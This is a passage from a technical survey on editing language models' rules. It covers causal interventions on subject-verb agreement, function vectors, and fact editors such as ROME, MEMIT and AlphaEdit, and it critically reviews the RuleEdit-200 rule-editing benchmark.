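Researchers who edit grammar usually find an edit on one set of sentences and test it on others, which the operator-swapping experiment did not do. Many of these edits work well, and some also work on other constructions and even other languages. But most of them change the information that a rule uses, such as whether the subject is plural, rather than the rule itself.

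### Copying part of one run into another

The main tool is the interchange intervention, which Feucht and colleagues used to copy activations between sums and questions about months. Researchers call the run that supplies the activations the source and the run that receives them the base. They use a theory of how the model works to predict how the intervention should change the base run's output. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, grade such theories by the share of interventions that produce the predicted output.

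The hard part is knowing what to copy, as a tiny network from their paper shows. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. It computes

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ$$

and answers "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is positive, which gives the right answer for all four possible inputs. One might guess that $h_1$ stores the first input. If so, copying $h_1$ from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should turn the answer to "true". But the total comes to 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the answer stays "false". The guess fails because each neuron mixes both inputs. Rotating the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20° recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ exactly, and swapping those coordinates works every time. The network does keep its two inputs apart, but along directions that don't line up with its neurons.

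Distributed alignment search, the method Geiger and colleagues introduced, learns such directions by training. In the simplest version there is one direction $a$, a vector of length 1. If $b$ and $s$ are the activations at the same place in the base and source runs, the intervention replaces $b$ with

$$b' = b + (s\cdot a - b\cdot a)\,a$$

This gives $b'$ the source's value along $a$ and leaves everything at right angles to $a$ unchanged. The search starts from a random direction and adjusts it until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. The model's weights stay fixed.

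Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, use this example of subject–verb agreement:

1. Run the model on the base, "The author near the senators", which it should continue with "is".
2. Run it on the source, "The authors near the senators", which it should continue with "are".
3. Repeat the base run, but at the word "author" replace the component along $a$ with the value from "authors".
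4. Check whether the model now continues the base sentence with "are".

They score the swap by how much it raises the odds of "are" against "is". If $p$ is a probability before the swap and $p'$ the same probability after it, the score is

$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\cdot\frac{p'(\text{are})}{p'(\text{is})}\right)$$

so 0 means no effect. CausalGym has 29 grammatical tasks of this kind. For each one, Arora and colleagues learned directions from 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 100 others, in nine models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. In the 1-billion-parameter model, Pythia-1B, distributed alignment search scored 10.74 on average, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 46,000. Directions taken from ordinary probes scored 3.66, and random directions 0.03.

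Some of that success reflects the power of the search. As a control, the researchers replaced the two correct continuations with arbitrary words, so that "he" and "she" became "dog" and "give". Distributed alignment search could often switch between those too. After subtracting the control results, its score in Pythia-1B fell to 3.34, below the probe's 4.24. The search even found effects in a model with only random initial weights.

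The control directions also had to work on unseen sentences, so unseen sentences are a weaker test here than unseen sums would be. A new sum usually has a new answer, while a new sentence about an author still takes "is" or "are". Edits that carry over to words or constructions not used in the search are better evidence.

### Flipping the number of the subject

In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) switched the subject's number between singular and plural in BERT without using a source sentence. BERT is an older model that predicts a hidden word from the words on both sides. A typical test sentence is "The author that the teachers admire is happy", with "is" hidden.

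To find where BERT represents grammatical number, they trained a linear classifier to tell singular from plural subjects, erased the direction it used, and trained another on what was left, repeating this until they had eight directions. They then multiplied the activations' coordinates along those directions by −4, which reverses their sign and makes them four times as large. Before the edit, BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time. When they applied the edit to every word at layer 8, it chose the wrong verb 84.6% of the time.

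Editing BERT only at the subject's position in that layer was much less effective, and BERT still chose correctly 57.5% of the time. This seems to be because some sentences mark the subject's number twice and BERT spreads the information over several positions. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", for example, the verb "admires" is singular too. When the subject was the only clue, editing its position alone in the early layers brought accuracy close to zero. So an editor who misses one copy of the information may wrongly conclude that the direction doesn't matter.

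In their one test of locality, Hao and Linzen applied the edit to words other than nouns and verbs, and BERT predicted those words as well as before. Editing eight random directions instead multiplied BERT's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 52.8.

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) reports a similar result in six newer models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. In each model, a single direction in a late layer controlled subject-verb agreement. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", reflecting the activations along that direction cut the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. This change would score about 6.5 on CausalGym's scale.

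The edit also worked when the models wrote freely. Given "We hold these truths to be self-evident" from the Declaration of Independence, GPT-2 Medium continued with "all men is created equal, that they is endowed". Schiffman had found the direction using only "is", "are", "was" and "were", but errors also appeared in other verbs and other parts of speech.

### Moving a verb into another clause

Agreement also depends on sentence structure. In "The skater the officers love is happy", the verb "is" must match "skater" because "officers" belongs to the relative clause "the officers love". A model that misjudged where the clause ends might write "are".

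Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, tried to cause that mistake with a method they call AlterRep. They trained classifiers to tell words inside relative clauses from words outside them, again finding eight directions in BERT. Their training sentences used only past-tense verbs, which mostly look the same in the singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to contain information about number. They then hid the main verb and pushed its activations to the "inside" or "outside" end of those directions.

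Pushing the verb "inside" raised the probability of the wrong form by up to 14 percentage points, from about 8%, so the model still gave most of the probability to the right form. Pushing it "outside", where it belongs, lowered the error by at most 2 points, though there was little room to improve. Among sentences that BERT originally got wrong, pushing the verb "outside" lowered the error by up to 16 points.

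These effects are modest, but they fit the grammatical rule. The edit caused no significant change when both nouns had the same number or when the sentence had no relative clause, and random directions did not reproduce the pattern. Directions learned from one type of relative clause also affected the others, though less strongly. A probe could detect clause boundaries in every layer, but the edit had the predicted effect only in the middle layers, so information that a probe can detect may play no part in the model's answer.

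AlterRep changed the activations at only one position, which may partly explain why its effect was so much smaller than the one Hao and Linzen found. Editing one position at layer 8 was also fairly ineffective in Hao and Linzen's experiment.

### Changing an input or changing the rule

All these edits can make a model write "are" after a singular subject. That doesn't show that the model follows a different rule, because it may be applying the old rule to altered information. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) describes a real alternative, in which the verb agrees with the most recent noun. When their training sentences fitted both rules, small transformers mostly learned this one. The alternative gives a simple way to tell the two kinds of edit apart:

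| Prompt | Ordinary agreement | Subject's number flipped | Verb agrees with the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The key next to the cabinets | is | are | are |
| The keys next to the cabinet | are | is | is |
| The key next to the cabinet | is | are | is |
| The keys next to the cabinets | are | is | are |

When the two nouns differ in number, flipping the subject's number and changing the agreement rule produce the same verb. Only prompts in which the nouns match in number can distinguish the two edits.

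AlterRep is harder to classify from its outputs. It changed which clause the verb seemed to be in, and errors appeared only when the nouns differed in number. Those errors would occur if verbs had begun to agree with the nearest noun, or if the model had applied the ordinary rule to the wrong clause. A phrase with no relative clause, such as "the key next to the cabinets", could help distinguish the two. The nearest-noun rule gives "are", while an edit limited to relative clauses should leave "is" unchanged.

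None of these agreement studies made verbs agree with a different noun. The reflections by Hao and Linzen and by Schiffman do change the rule in a limited sense. They can be applied without knowing the subject's number, so a model with the reflection permanently on would follow a new rule that verbs must disagree with their subjects. Copying a value from "authors" into "author" doesn't change the rule, since it makes the verb plural whatever the subject was.

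But reflecting a direction that carries the subject's number can only reverse that number. To make the verb agree with another noun, an editor would have to change where the model gets the number from, which probably means changing attention. English word order adds a further problem for agreement with the object. In "The author admires the teachers", a model that reads from left to right has to choose the verb before it sees the object.

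Schiffman's work on a task with several steps makes the difference between an input and a rule more concrete. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model has to notice that John appears twice and answer "Mary". Schiffman found two sets of directions that matter, one at the repeated name and one at the final word, and fitted a matrix $A$ that predicts the state at the final word from the state at the repeated name:

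$$\hat z_{\text{final}} = \bar z_{\text{final}} + A\,(z_{\text{name}} - \bar z_{\text{name}})$$

The matrix $A$ predicted 61–87% of the change in the final state when Schiffman swapped the state at the repeated name. Flipping the state at either place reversed the model's choice of name. Here the states are the inputs and outputs of a computation that $A$ summarises, and Schiffman edited the states but not the computation.

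A few studies come closer to changing a rule. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined small models trained on sequences of brackets. Forcing every attention head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens changed how well the models applied a rule about nested brackets to unfamiliar sequences. Heads that detect violations supported the rule, so models that relied on them got worse. Another kind of head suppressed the rule, and some models followed it better when attention was made uniform. The intervention changed which rule governs new inputs, but it altered every head at once in models that do only one task, so it is weak evidence about whether anyone could make the change selectively in a large language model.

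*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) uses a more selective method. It prunes attention heads from a small trained transformer to look for separate subnetworks for two rules, one based on sentence structure and the other on word order. If a model contains both subnetworks, turning one set of heads off and another on would be a true switch between rules. A model trained on ordinary English may have no competent subnetwork for an ungrammatical rule, in which case it could not be switched to that rule this way.

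Other edits supply a rule's trigger without changing the rule, though the result can look like a rule change. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), a model had learned a rule that applies only when a certain word is present. Copying the output of an early attention block from a sentence with that word into a neutral sentence made the model follow the rule there too, and its output remained grammatical. The edit supplied the signal that the word was present but did not alter how the model responds to that signal.

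### How widely a grammatical edit applies

Many grammatical constructions share a structural element, so one edit might affect all of them. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "ate" has no object after it because "what" already fills that role. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" has the same kind of gap. A model that tracks gaps should predict a full stop after "ate" rather than a word such as "him".

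Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested seven such constructions in models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. They used distributed alignment search to learn directions from some constructions and applied them to others. In sentences with a single clause between the displaced word and its gap, the directions transferred significantly better to other constructions than to either of two controls at every position tested. One control was subject–verb agreement. The other had the same possible next words but no gap, so the directions are unlikely to work simply by making a full stop more probable. Transfer was weaker for some constructions, including relative clauses, and did not seem to extend between sentences with one intervening clause and sentences with two.

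Similar directions also work across languages. Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, studied three constructions, including agreement, in fifteen languages and four models. An edit learned in one language changed the grammar of the others significantly more than it changed controls with unrelated words or different constructions. The effect was stronger between languages with similar grammar. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which covers agreement in 29 languages, likewise reports that languages partly share circuits. How much they share depends mainly on whether both languages must mark the same grammatical distinction.

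This helps an edit's generality but hurts its locality. A correction to agreement in Italian may also improve Spanish. But someone who wanted verbs to disagree with their subjects only in English would have to stop the edit from spreading to German.

### Grammar in neurons and weights

Edits to individual neurons have mostly been weaker. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, took a method for finding the neurons behind a fact and applied it to pairs such as "this horse" and "these horses". In BERT, it found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones. Switching off the plural neuron made "these" and "several" less likely, as the rule would suggest, but it also made "scattered" less likely, which merely tends to appear with plural nouns. Suppressing the selected neurons overturned at most 5.2% of the model's choices.

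Editing better-chosen neurons may have a larger effect. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that a sparse circuit captures most of Pythia-1B's agreement behaviour, although its neurons change their connections during training.

Niu and colleagues also tried a lasting edit, using Meng and colleagues' fact editor to make GPT-2 XL continue "The authors near the taxi drivers" with "is". The edit worked for that subject, but "The pilots near the taxi drivers" still took a plural verb, so the editor had stored something like a fact about authors. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) sets a more useful test for grammar repairs. It edits with simple sentences containing verbs that models often conjugate wrongly, then checks the same verbs in more complex sentences.

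### Correcting predictions about code

A model that writes code has to follow the programming language's strict rules without a program enforcing them. In one coding task, type prediction, the model fills in missing labels that mark a variable as a whole number, a piece of text and so on. Programmers can add these labels in languages such as Python and TypeScript.

In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) made edits that don't affect what a program does, such as renaming a variable, until the model predicted the wrong type. Steering vectors then restored the correct prediction and performed comparably to fine-tuning on the task. Vectors computed from Python code also corrected mistakes in TypeScript, and vice versa.

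That is far for an activation edit to transfer, because the two languages write types differently. But Lucchetti and Guha's test design suggests that the models already knew how to find the answer, because they had predicted these types correctly before the irrelevant changes misled them. The vector therefore seems to restore an ability that the altered text had disrupted. The experiment gives little reason to expect that steering could teach a model the type rules of a language it had never learned.

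*Neuron Patching* (Gu et al., 2023) introduced MINT, a method for making much narrower repairs. When a code model predicts a wrong token, MINT scores each neuron by how much it contributed to the mistake, then calculates and applies a correction to a high-scoring neuron. If the right token still isn't the model's top prediction, MINT patches another neuron, and it continues until the prediction is right or it reaches a limit. A wrong line of code may need several repairs in a row, one for each wrong token.

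MINT's stopping condition checks only the token under repair. A patch that fixes a missing bracket in one program might also help with brackets elsewhere, but MINT doesn't test for this. In fact-editing terms, it optimises for edit success, not generality. There is better evidence that Lucchetti and Guha's vectors generalise, but they have to stay switched on.

### Vectors that carry a task

Some vectors change the whole task a model performs. If a prompt reads "hot: cold, tall: short, fast:", a language model will usually continue with "slow", following the pattern of opposites in the examples. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

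Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of attention heads carry a compact representation of the task. To build a function vector, one averages each of these heads' outputs over many prompts that demonstrate the task, then adds the averages together:

$$v = \sum_{j\in\mathcal{H}} \bar{o}_j$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the chosen set of heads and $\bar{o}_j$ is the average output of head $j$. Adding $v$ to the residual stream in a middle layer makes the model carry out the task on a new word with no examples in the prompt. The same addition also works in ordinary prose unlike the original lists.

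Todd and colleagues found that task vectors often contain information about which words are possible answers, but that this information was not enough to reconstruct a working vector. This suggests that the antonym vector does more than make adjectives more likely. Adding vectors for different tasks also produced, to some extent, a vector for a combined task.

The vectors don't capture everything the examples convey. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) notes that injecting a task vector, a relative of the function vector, only partly recovers the behaviour that examples produce.

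### Turning a prompt into a change of weights

A function vector stops working when the experimenter stops adding it. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) tries to make the effect of an instruction permanent, so that the model behaves as if the instruction were still in the prompt.

A little algebra shows why this is possible. Let $z$ be the vector that enters an MLP when the model sees only the question, and $z_I$ the vector that enters when an instruction comes first. If $W$ is the MLP's first matrix, the editor wants a change $\Delta W$ for which the question alone has the same effect as the question with the instruction, so that $(W+\Delta W)z = Wz_I$. One solution is

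$$\Delta W = \frac{W(z_I - z)\,z^\top}{\lVert z\rVert^2}$$

Multiplying this by $z$ gives $W(z_I - z)$, which is the missing difference. This solution is exact for one question, but another question has a different $z$ and $z_I$ and would need a different $\Delta W$. A useful edit needs a single $\Delta W$ that works reasonably well for all the questions.

The paper's algorithm searches for that compromise one layer at a time. For each of many example completions, it runs the original model with the instruction and the partly edited model without it, and measures the difference in their attention outputs. It averages these differences to get a fixed vector that the edited layer always adds. It then uses a least-squares fit to compute a change to the weight matrix, whose effect can vary with the input.

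A weight change $\Delta W$ alters a layer's output on input $X$ by $\Delta W X$. *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) replaces this term with a fixed vector added at every token position, which leaves the weights unchanged, and reports nearly the same accuracy. Because the vector is the same for every question, it can't contain a separate calculation for each one. Where it works as well as a weight update, the update probably did little more than push the model towards something that its later layers could already do.

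### Installing a procedure or selecting one

Function vectors almost certainly select a procedure that the model has already learned. The antonym vector comes from runs in which the model was already giving antonyms, and the same vector works for "hot" and "fast", so the rest of the network must supply "cold" and "slow". The best counterargument is that vectors can sometimes be added together, and the combined task may be one that no prompt demonstrated. But the model could already do each part of that task.

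An edit made from a prompt can do more than select an existing ability, depending on the prompt. "Answer in French" only selects one, but a prompt can also define something new, such as the false geometric mean $\sqrt{a+b}$ from Wang and colleagues' test. A capable model can follow that definition while it is in the prompt, because it knows how to add and take square roots. If the edited model kept using $\sqrt{a+b}$ for new numbers without the prompt, it would be reasonable to say that the edit had installed a rule. The model could already do each step, but combining them this way, and doing so whenever it is asked for a geometric mean, would be new.

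The prompted model also sets a rough upper limit for this method, because the algorithm aims only to copy what the prompt does. If a model can't carry out a procedure when given explicit instructions, matching its activations under those instructions is unlikely to help. Comparing the prompted and edited models also helps diagnose failures. If the prompted model gives 5 for the altered mean of 16 and 9 but the edited model gives 12, the model can carry out the procedure and the edit failed to capture the instruction. If both give 12, the model needs training on the procedure.

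## What happens when a fact editor is given a rule?

The best-known weight editors calculate a change from a formula instead of training the model on examples. This approach is called locate-then-edit because the editor first finds the part of the network that matters most for recalling a fact, then changes the weights there. Several groups have since tried using the same editors to change rules, such as formulas and legal penalties. The results are mixed, largely because of the formula the editors use to calculate changes.

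### Locating a fact

Meng and colleagues located facts with a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the experimenters save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" much less likely.
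3. In the third run, they add the noise again but restore one saved vector, at one position and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring one vector at the last token of the subject's name, in layer 15, brought back 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, over ten neighbouring layers, brought back 6.6 points, while restoring only the attention outputs brought back 1.6.

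Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject at the last token of the subject's name. Attention in later layers then copies that information to the end of the prompt.

### Writing a new fact into one matrix

ROME (rank-one model editing) changes $W$, the second of the two matrices in one of the model's MLPs. It treats $W$ as a memory that returns a value for each key. The key $k$ is the input to $W$, and the value $Wk$ is the MLP's output.

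To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME first computes a key for the Space Needle. It runs the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and averages the vectors at the last token. Then it searches for a new value $v_*$ that makes the model predict "Paris" when $v_*$ replaces the MLP's output at that token. The search penalises values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower.

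Many matrices would map the new key $k_*$ to $v_*$. ROME picks the one that disturbs the memory's existing contents least, measured by squared error:

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_*-Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use. Nobody has a list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text.

To see what $C$ does, consider a toy memory where each key has two entries and each value is a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris. The memory holds four Seattle landmarks, each with key (1, 0) and value 1, and one unrelated item with key (0, 1) and value 0. The weights that fit these items are $W = (1, 0)$, and $C$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 1.

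The Space Needle has key (1, 1), so its value is 1, or Seattle. The editor wants −1, a change of −2. Since $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the product of this with $k_*$ is 1.25, the new weights are

$$\hat W = (1, 0) + \frac{-2}{1.25}\,(0.25,\ 1) = (0.6,\ -1.6)$$

The Space Needle's value becomes 0.6 − 1.6 = −1, which means Paris. The other landmarks fall from 1 to 0.6 and stay in Seattle. If the editor had ignored $C$ and changed both weights equally, the weights would have become (0, −1), and the other landmarks would have fallen to 0, between the two cities. So using $C$ puts most of the change in the weight that other knowledge depends on less.

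### Editing thousands of facts

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and applying it thousands of times in a row ruins a model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to insert many facts together. It drops the demand that each new key return exactly its new value, and looks for the best compromise between new and old associations:

$$\Delta = (V_1 - WK_1)\,K_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

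The columns of $K_1$ and $V_1$ are the new keys and values. $C_0$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over ordinary text, multiplied by $\lambda$, which is typically 15,000. As *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains, $\lambda$ sets how much weight the edit gives to keeping old associations relative to adding new ones.

MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J. For each fact, it finds the residual stream vector the model needs after layer 8 to give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current vector and this one, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest.

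With 10,000 new facts inserted, GPT-J gave the new answer for 96.7% of them, and for 89.7% when the prompts were paraphrased. It scored 26.6% on unrelated facts, compared with 27.0% before the edit. When ROME inserted the same facts one after another, the model scored 21.0% on the new facts and 0.9% on unrelated ones.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the compromise. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions that those keys barely use. A matrix $P$ then confines the update to these directions. If $K_0$ holds the protected keys, $\Delta P K_0 = 0$, so

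$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

and the protected facts keep their values. Real keys use every direction a little, so in practice the editor counts a direction as free when the protected keys' use of it falls below a small threshold.

After 2,000 sequential edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit succeeded on 98.9% of the new facts and MEMIT on 65.7%. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, AlphaEdit scored 67.9% and MEMIT 51.6%, down from 89.5% for the unedited model. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys it sampled, so some damage to other facts is unsurprising.

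In the toy memory, the three editors behave like this:

| Editor | New weights | Space Needle | Other landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| ROME | (0.6, −1.6) | −1 | 0.6 |
| MEMIT | (0.78, −0.89) | −0.11 | 0.78 |
| AlphaEdit | (1, −2) | −1 | 1 |

The MEMIT row uses $C$ from the example as $C_0$. The AlphaEdit row protects only the landmarks and leaves out a term that keeps the update small.

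### Why a subject's key suits a fact

ROME's formula also gives the edit's effect on every other input. If an input has key $k$, the MLP's output changes by

$$\hat W k - Wk = \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1}k}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}\,(v_*-Wk_*)$$

The fraction measures how closely $k$ resembles the edited key. Every input therefore receives the same vector, scaled by this fraction. In the toy memory, the other landmarks have a resemblance of 0.2, so they moved by 0.2 × −2 = −0.4.

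This works well for a fact. Nearly every paraphrase of a question about the Space Needle contains the name, so it produces nearly the same key and receives nearly the full change. Questions about other buildings produce different keys. One fixed vector is enough because the edited answer is always Paris.

The sum 2+3\*3 has no subject, so it is unclear which key an editor should use. A key from the final "=" might be specific to this sum, and then the edit would do nothing for 4+5\*2. If the key were common to all sums, 4+5\*2 would receive the same vector that made the model answer 15. That would help only if the vector encoded something like "work from left to right", which later layers then carried out. ROME's search for $v_*$ could return any vector that produces 15, including one that simply encodes "15".

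Niu, Liu and colleagues failed to change verb agreement with ROME because of the same problem. They tied the edit to "authors", so it had no effect on "pilots".

MEMIT has a better chance of changing a rule, because someone could give it hundreds of sums. It would then fit a linear regression from the MLP's neurons to the desired outputs. If the right change for each sum were nearly a linear function of those neurons, the edit would carry over to new sums and could fairly be called a change of rule. This is a conjecture, because the MEMIT and AlphaEdit experiments described above used facts.

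### The method began with rules

Researchers used rank-one editing to change rules before anyone used it to change facts. Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, for networks that generate images. They could, for example, make a network that draws horses put hats on them. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021) adapted it to networks that recognise images in *Editing a Classifier by Rewriting Its Prediction Rules*. One edit made a classifier treat snow under a vehicle like an ordinary road. Meng and colleagues, who credit the update rule to Bau's group, derived the exact formula for the kind of layer used in language models.

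These are rules in the sense that they cover an open-ended set of images. But each has a recognisable trigger, such as a horse's head, and a constant result, such as a hat. A memory of keys and values can hold a rule like that because the trigger produces a similar key in every picture and the same value is always right.

Neither the order of operations nor the formula for a geometric mean has one fixed result, but the formula has a name that a fact editor can use as a key.

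### Editing formulas that have names

Zhang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of named formulas called RuleEdit, a name it shares with a separate legal, medical and historical benchmark from Zhou's group. Their benchmark contains 80 rules related to geometry, each expressed as a formula, a description and a numerical instance. According to Wang and colleagues, it showed that existing editors struggle to carry a change from one form to the others.

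Wang and colleagues extended it to 200 rules from mathematics and physics, under the name RuleEdit-200. The Gemini language model helped write false versions of the rules, and a human annotator checked them. For the altered geometric mean, the three edits are:

- **Formula:** "The geometric mean of two numbers $a$ and $b$ is calculated by the formula:" should continue with $G = \sqrt{a+b}$.
- **Description:** "The geometric mean of two numbers can be described as" should continue with "taking the square root of the sum of the numbers".
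- **Instance:** a prompt that asks for the geometric mean of 16 and 9 should continue with $G = \sqrt{16+9} = 5$.

The benchmark measures edit success, generality and locality, and adds two scores of its own. Instance portability measures whether the edited model applies the new rule correctly to numerical cases. Rule understanding measures whether it gives the new rule consistently across the three forms. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, grades the answers.

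Wang and colleagues ran causal tracing on each form separately to decide where to edit. In Qwen2-7B, restoring the last token of the rule's name helped most around layers 3–5 for formulas and descriptions, and around layers 12–14 for instances. The other three models also had an early peak and a later one. Their editor, distributed multi-layer editing (DMLE), therefore uses one MEMIT-style update to write the formula and description together into the early layers, and a second to write the instance into the middle layers.

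The results for Qwen2-7B, in percent, were:

| Method | Edit success | Generality | Instance portability | Rule understanding | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.33 | 35.17 | 38.92 | 19.63 | 50.08 |
| MEMIT | 97.83 | 51.67 | 39.92 | 19.63 | 46.25 |
| GRACE | 95.16 | 1.67 | 3.17 | 2.25 | – |
| Rule in the prompt | 93.17 | 63.17 | 50.58 | 29.13 | – |
| DMLE | 98.17 | 63.33 | 64.58 | 87.63 | 52.08 |

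GRACE leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores edits separately and applies them when an input closely resembles an edited one. The fourth method states the new rule in the prompt.

DMLE has by far the highest rule understanding on all four models tested, but it reaches only 45.88% on LLaMA-3-8B. Part of the reason is that the edits themselves often fail in that model. Edit success there is 54.16% for DMLE and 53.50% for MEMIT. Stating the rule in the prompt worked 95.17% of the time, so the model could evidently produce the requested answers.

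### Better layers, or more of the answers?

Wang and colleagues attribute DMLE's lead to matching each form with the layers that matter for it. But DMLE also receives all three forms of a rule, while the baselines edit one form at a time and their scores are averaged. A model edited only with the formula has to work out the description, which DMLE has already written into the weights.

The paper's own ablation, which removes parts of the method to see what each contributes, separates these explanations fairly well. It compares four versions of the editor, all of which receive the three forms. These are the scores for Qwen2-7B, with MEMIT added for comparison:

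| Forms supplied | Layers | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time (MEMIT) | One block | 39.92 | 19.63 |
| All three, separate updates | One block | 50.58 | 82.50 |
| All three, one joint update | One block | 51.42 | 84.25 |
| All three, separate updates | Early and middle | 63.92 | 84.88 |
| All three, formula and description together (DMLE) | Early and middle | 64.58 | 87.63 |

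Rule understanding is 68 percentage points higher with DMLE than with MEMIT, and 63 of those points come from supplying all three forms without choosing special layers. On LLaMA-3-8B, the figures are 33.5 and 29.9. The cleanest test of layer choice compares the two versions that make separate updates, because they differ only in which layers they update. In that comparison, choosing the layers adds about 2 points of rule understanding on each model.

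So the high score for rule understanding mostly reflects how much of the answer the editor supplied. The worked example for the geometric mean supports this, because the prompt that tests whether the new rule has reached the description is identical to the description prompt DMLE used for the edit. If the other rules are tested this way, rule understanding is partly a second measure of edit success. That would also explain why DMLE scores higher on rule understanding than on paraphrases with all four models, while ROME and MEMIT score higher on paraphrases.

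Choosing the layers helps instance portability more, adding 13 points on Qwen2-7B and 5 on LLaMA-3-8B, but causal tracing may not be the reason for the gain. All three forms share the name "geometric mean", so they have similar keys, and a least-squares update to one matrix has to compromise between three values. Moving the instance to other layers would reduce this conflict even if tracing had chosen those layers badly. The version with two groups of layers may also change more of the network. Wang and colleagues could test whether tracing matters by swapping the groups, with instances in the early layers and formulas in the middle ones. If tracing had found the right places, the swapped version should do clearly worse. Researchers disagree about whether tracing a fact shows the best place to edit it.

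The tracing results need a different explanation from the paper's, which links the later peak for instances to the role of middle layers in numerical computation. One of the tracing prompts is "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is". At the word "mean", the model hasn't yet read any of the numbers, so the vector there can't contain a calculation with them, but it can carry information about which operation to perform. The later peak may occur because the model keeps this information at the name for longer when it has numbers to process.

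One joint update in one block reaches 84.25%, so on this measure a single block of layers can nearly hold a whole rule coherently, although Wang and colleagues argue that this is unlikely. Plain MEMIT seems to fail more because of the value it stores than because it edits only one block. The formula and description have the same subject, so an edit to the formula should reach both through nearly the same key. If the model still describes the old rule, the stored value is probably closer to the string "$\sqrt{a+b}$" than to the idea of adding and taking a root.

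### Do the tests use new numbers?

Instance portability is the better measure of a rule, as long as the test cases differ from the one used for the edit. In the paper's worked example, they barely differ. The edit used 16 and 9 and the test uses 12 and 13, but both pairs add up to 25, so the answer is 5 in both cases.

In its standard form, MEMIT chooses a key by averaging over random texts that end with the subject's name, so the key for the instance is just the key for "geometric mean" and doesn't contain 16 or 9. An edit that made the model answer 5 whenever someone mentioned a geometric mean would pass this test.

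In its full output, the edited GPT-J wrote that $G$ equals the square root of 12 + 13, then the square root of 25, then 5. Before the edit, it had multiplied 12 by 13 and then failed to take the root. A model that had only memorised the answer would not have inserted the new numbers into the new formula, so the edited output is decent evidence that the formula carried over, but weak evidence about the last step. A pair such as 20 and 16 would be a better test, because the altered mean would be 6, the true mean about 17.9, and the memorised answer 5.

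In a second example, Wang and colleagues change the law of refraction, which describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another. Under the real law, each material's refractive index multiplied by the sine of the light's angle gives the same number on both sides of the boundary. Under the altered law, the index minus the sine is the same on both sides. The test question sets the two refractive indices to 1.5 and 1.2 and the sine of the first angle to 0.5. The edited model answered 0.2 for the sine of the second angle, which is correct under the altered law; the real law gives 0.625. But the paper doesn't print the instance used for this edit, so it's unclear whether the numbers were new. When asked for the same law in other words, the model produced a formula that matched neither version.

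The paper doesn't report how often the test answer equals the edited answer across RuleEdit-200. A stricter experiment would edit only the formula and the description, then test numerical cases with different answers. DMLE's 64.58% result doesn't show how well it would do in that experiment, because it had already been given a solved case of every rule.

### Changing a rule or redefining a word

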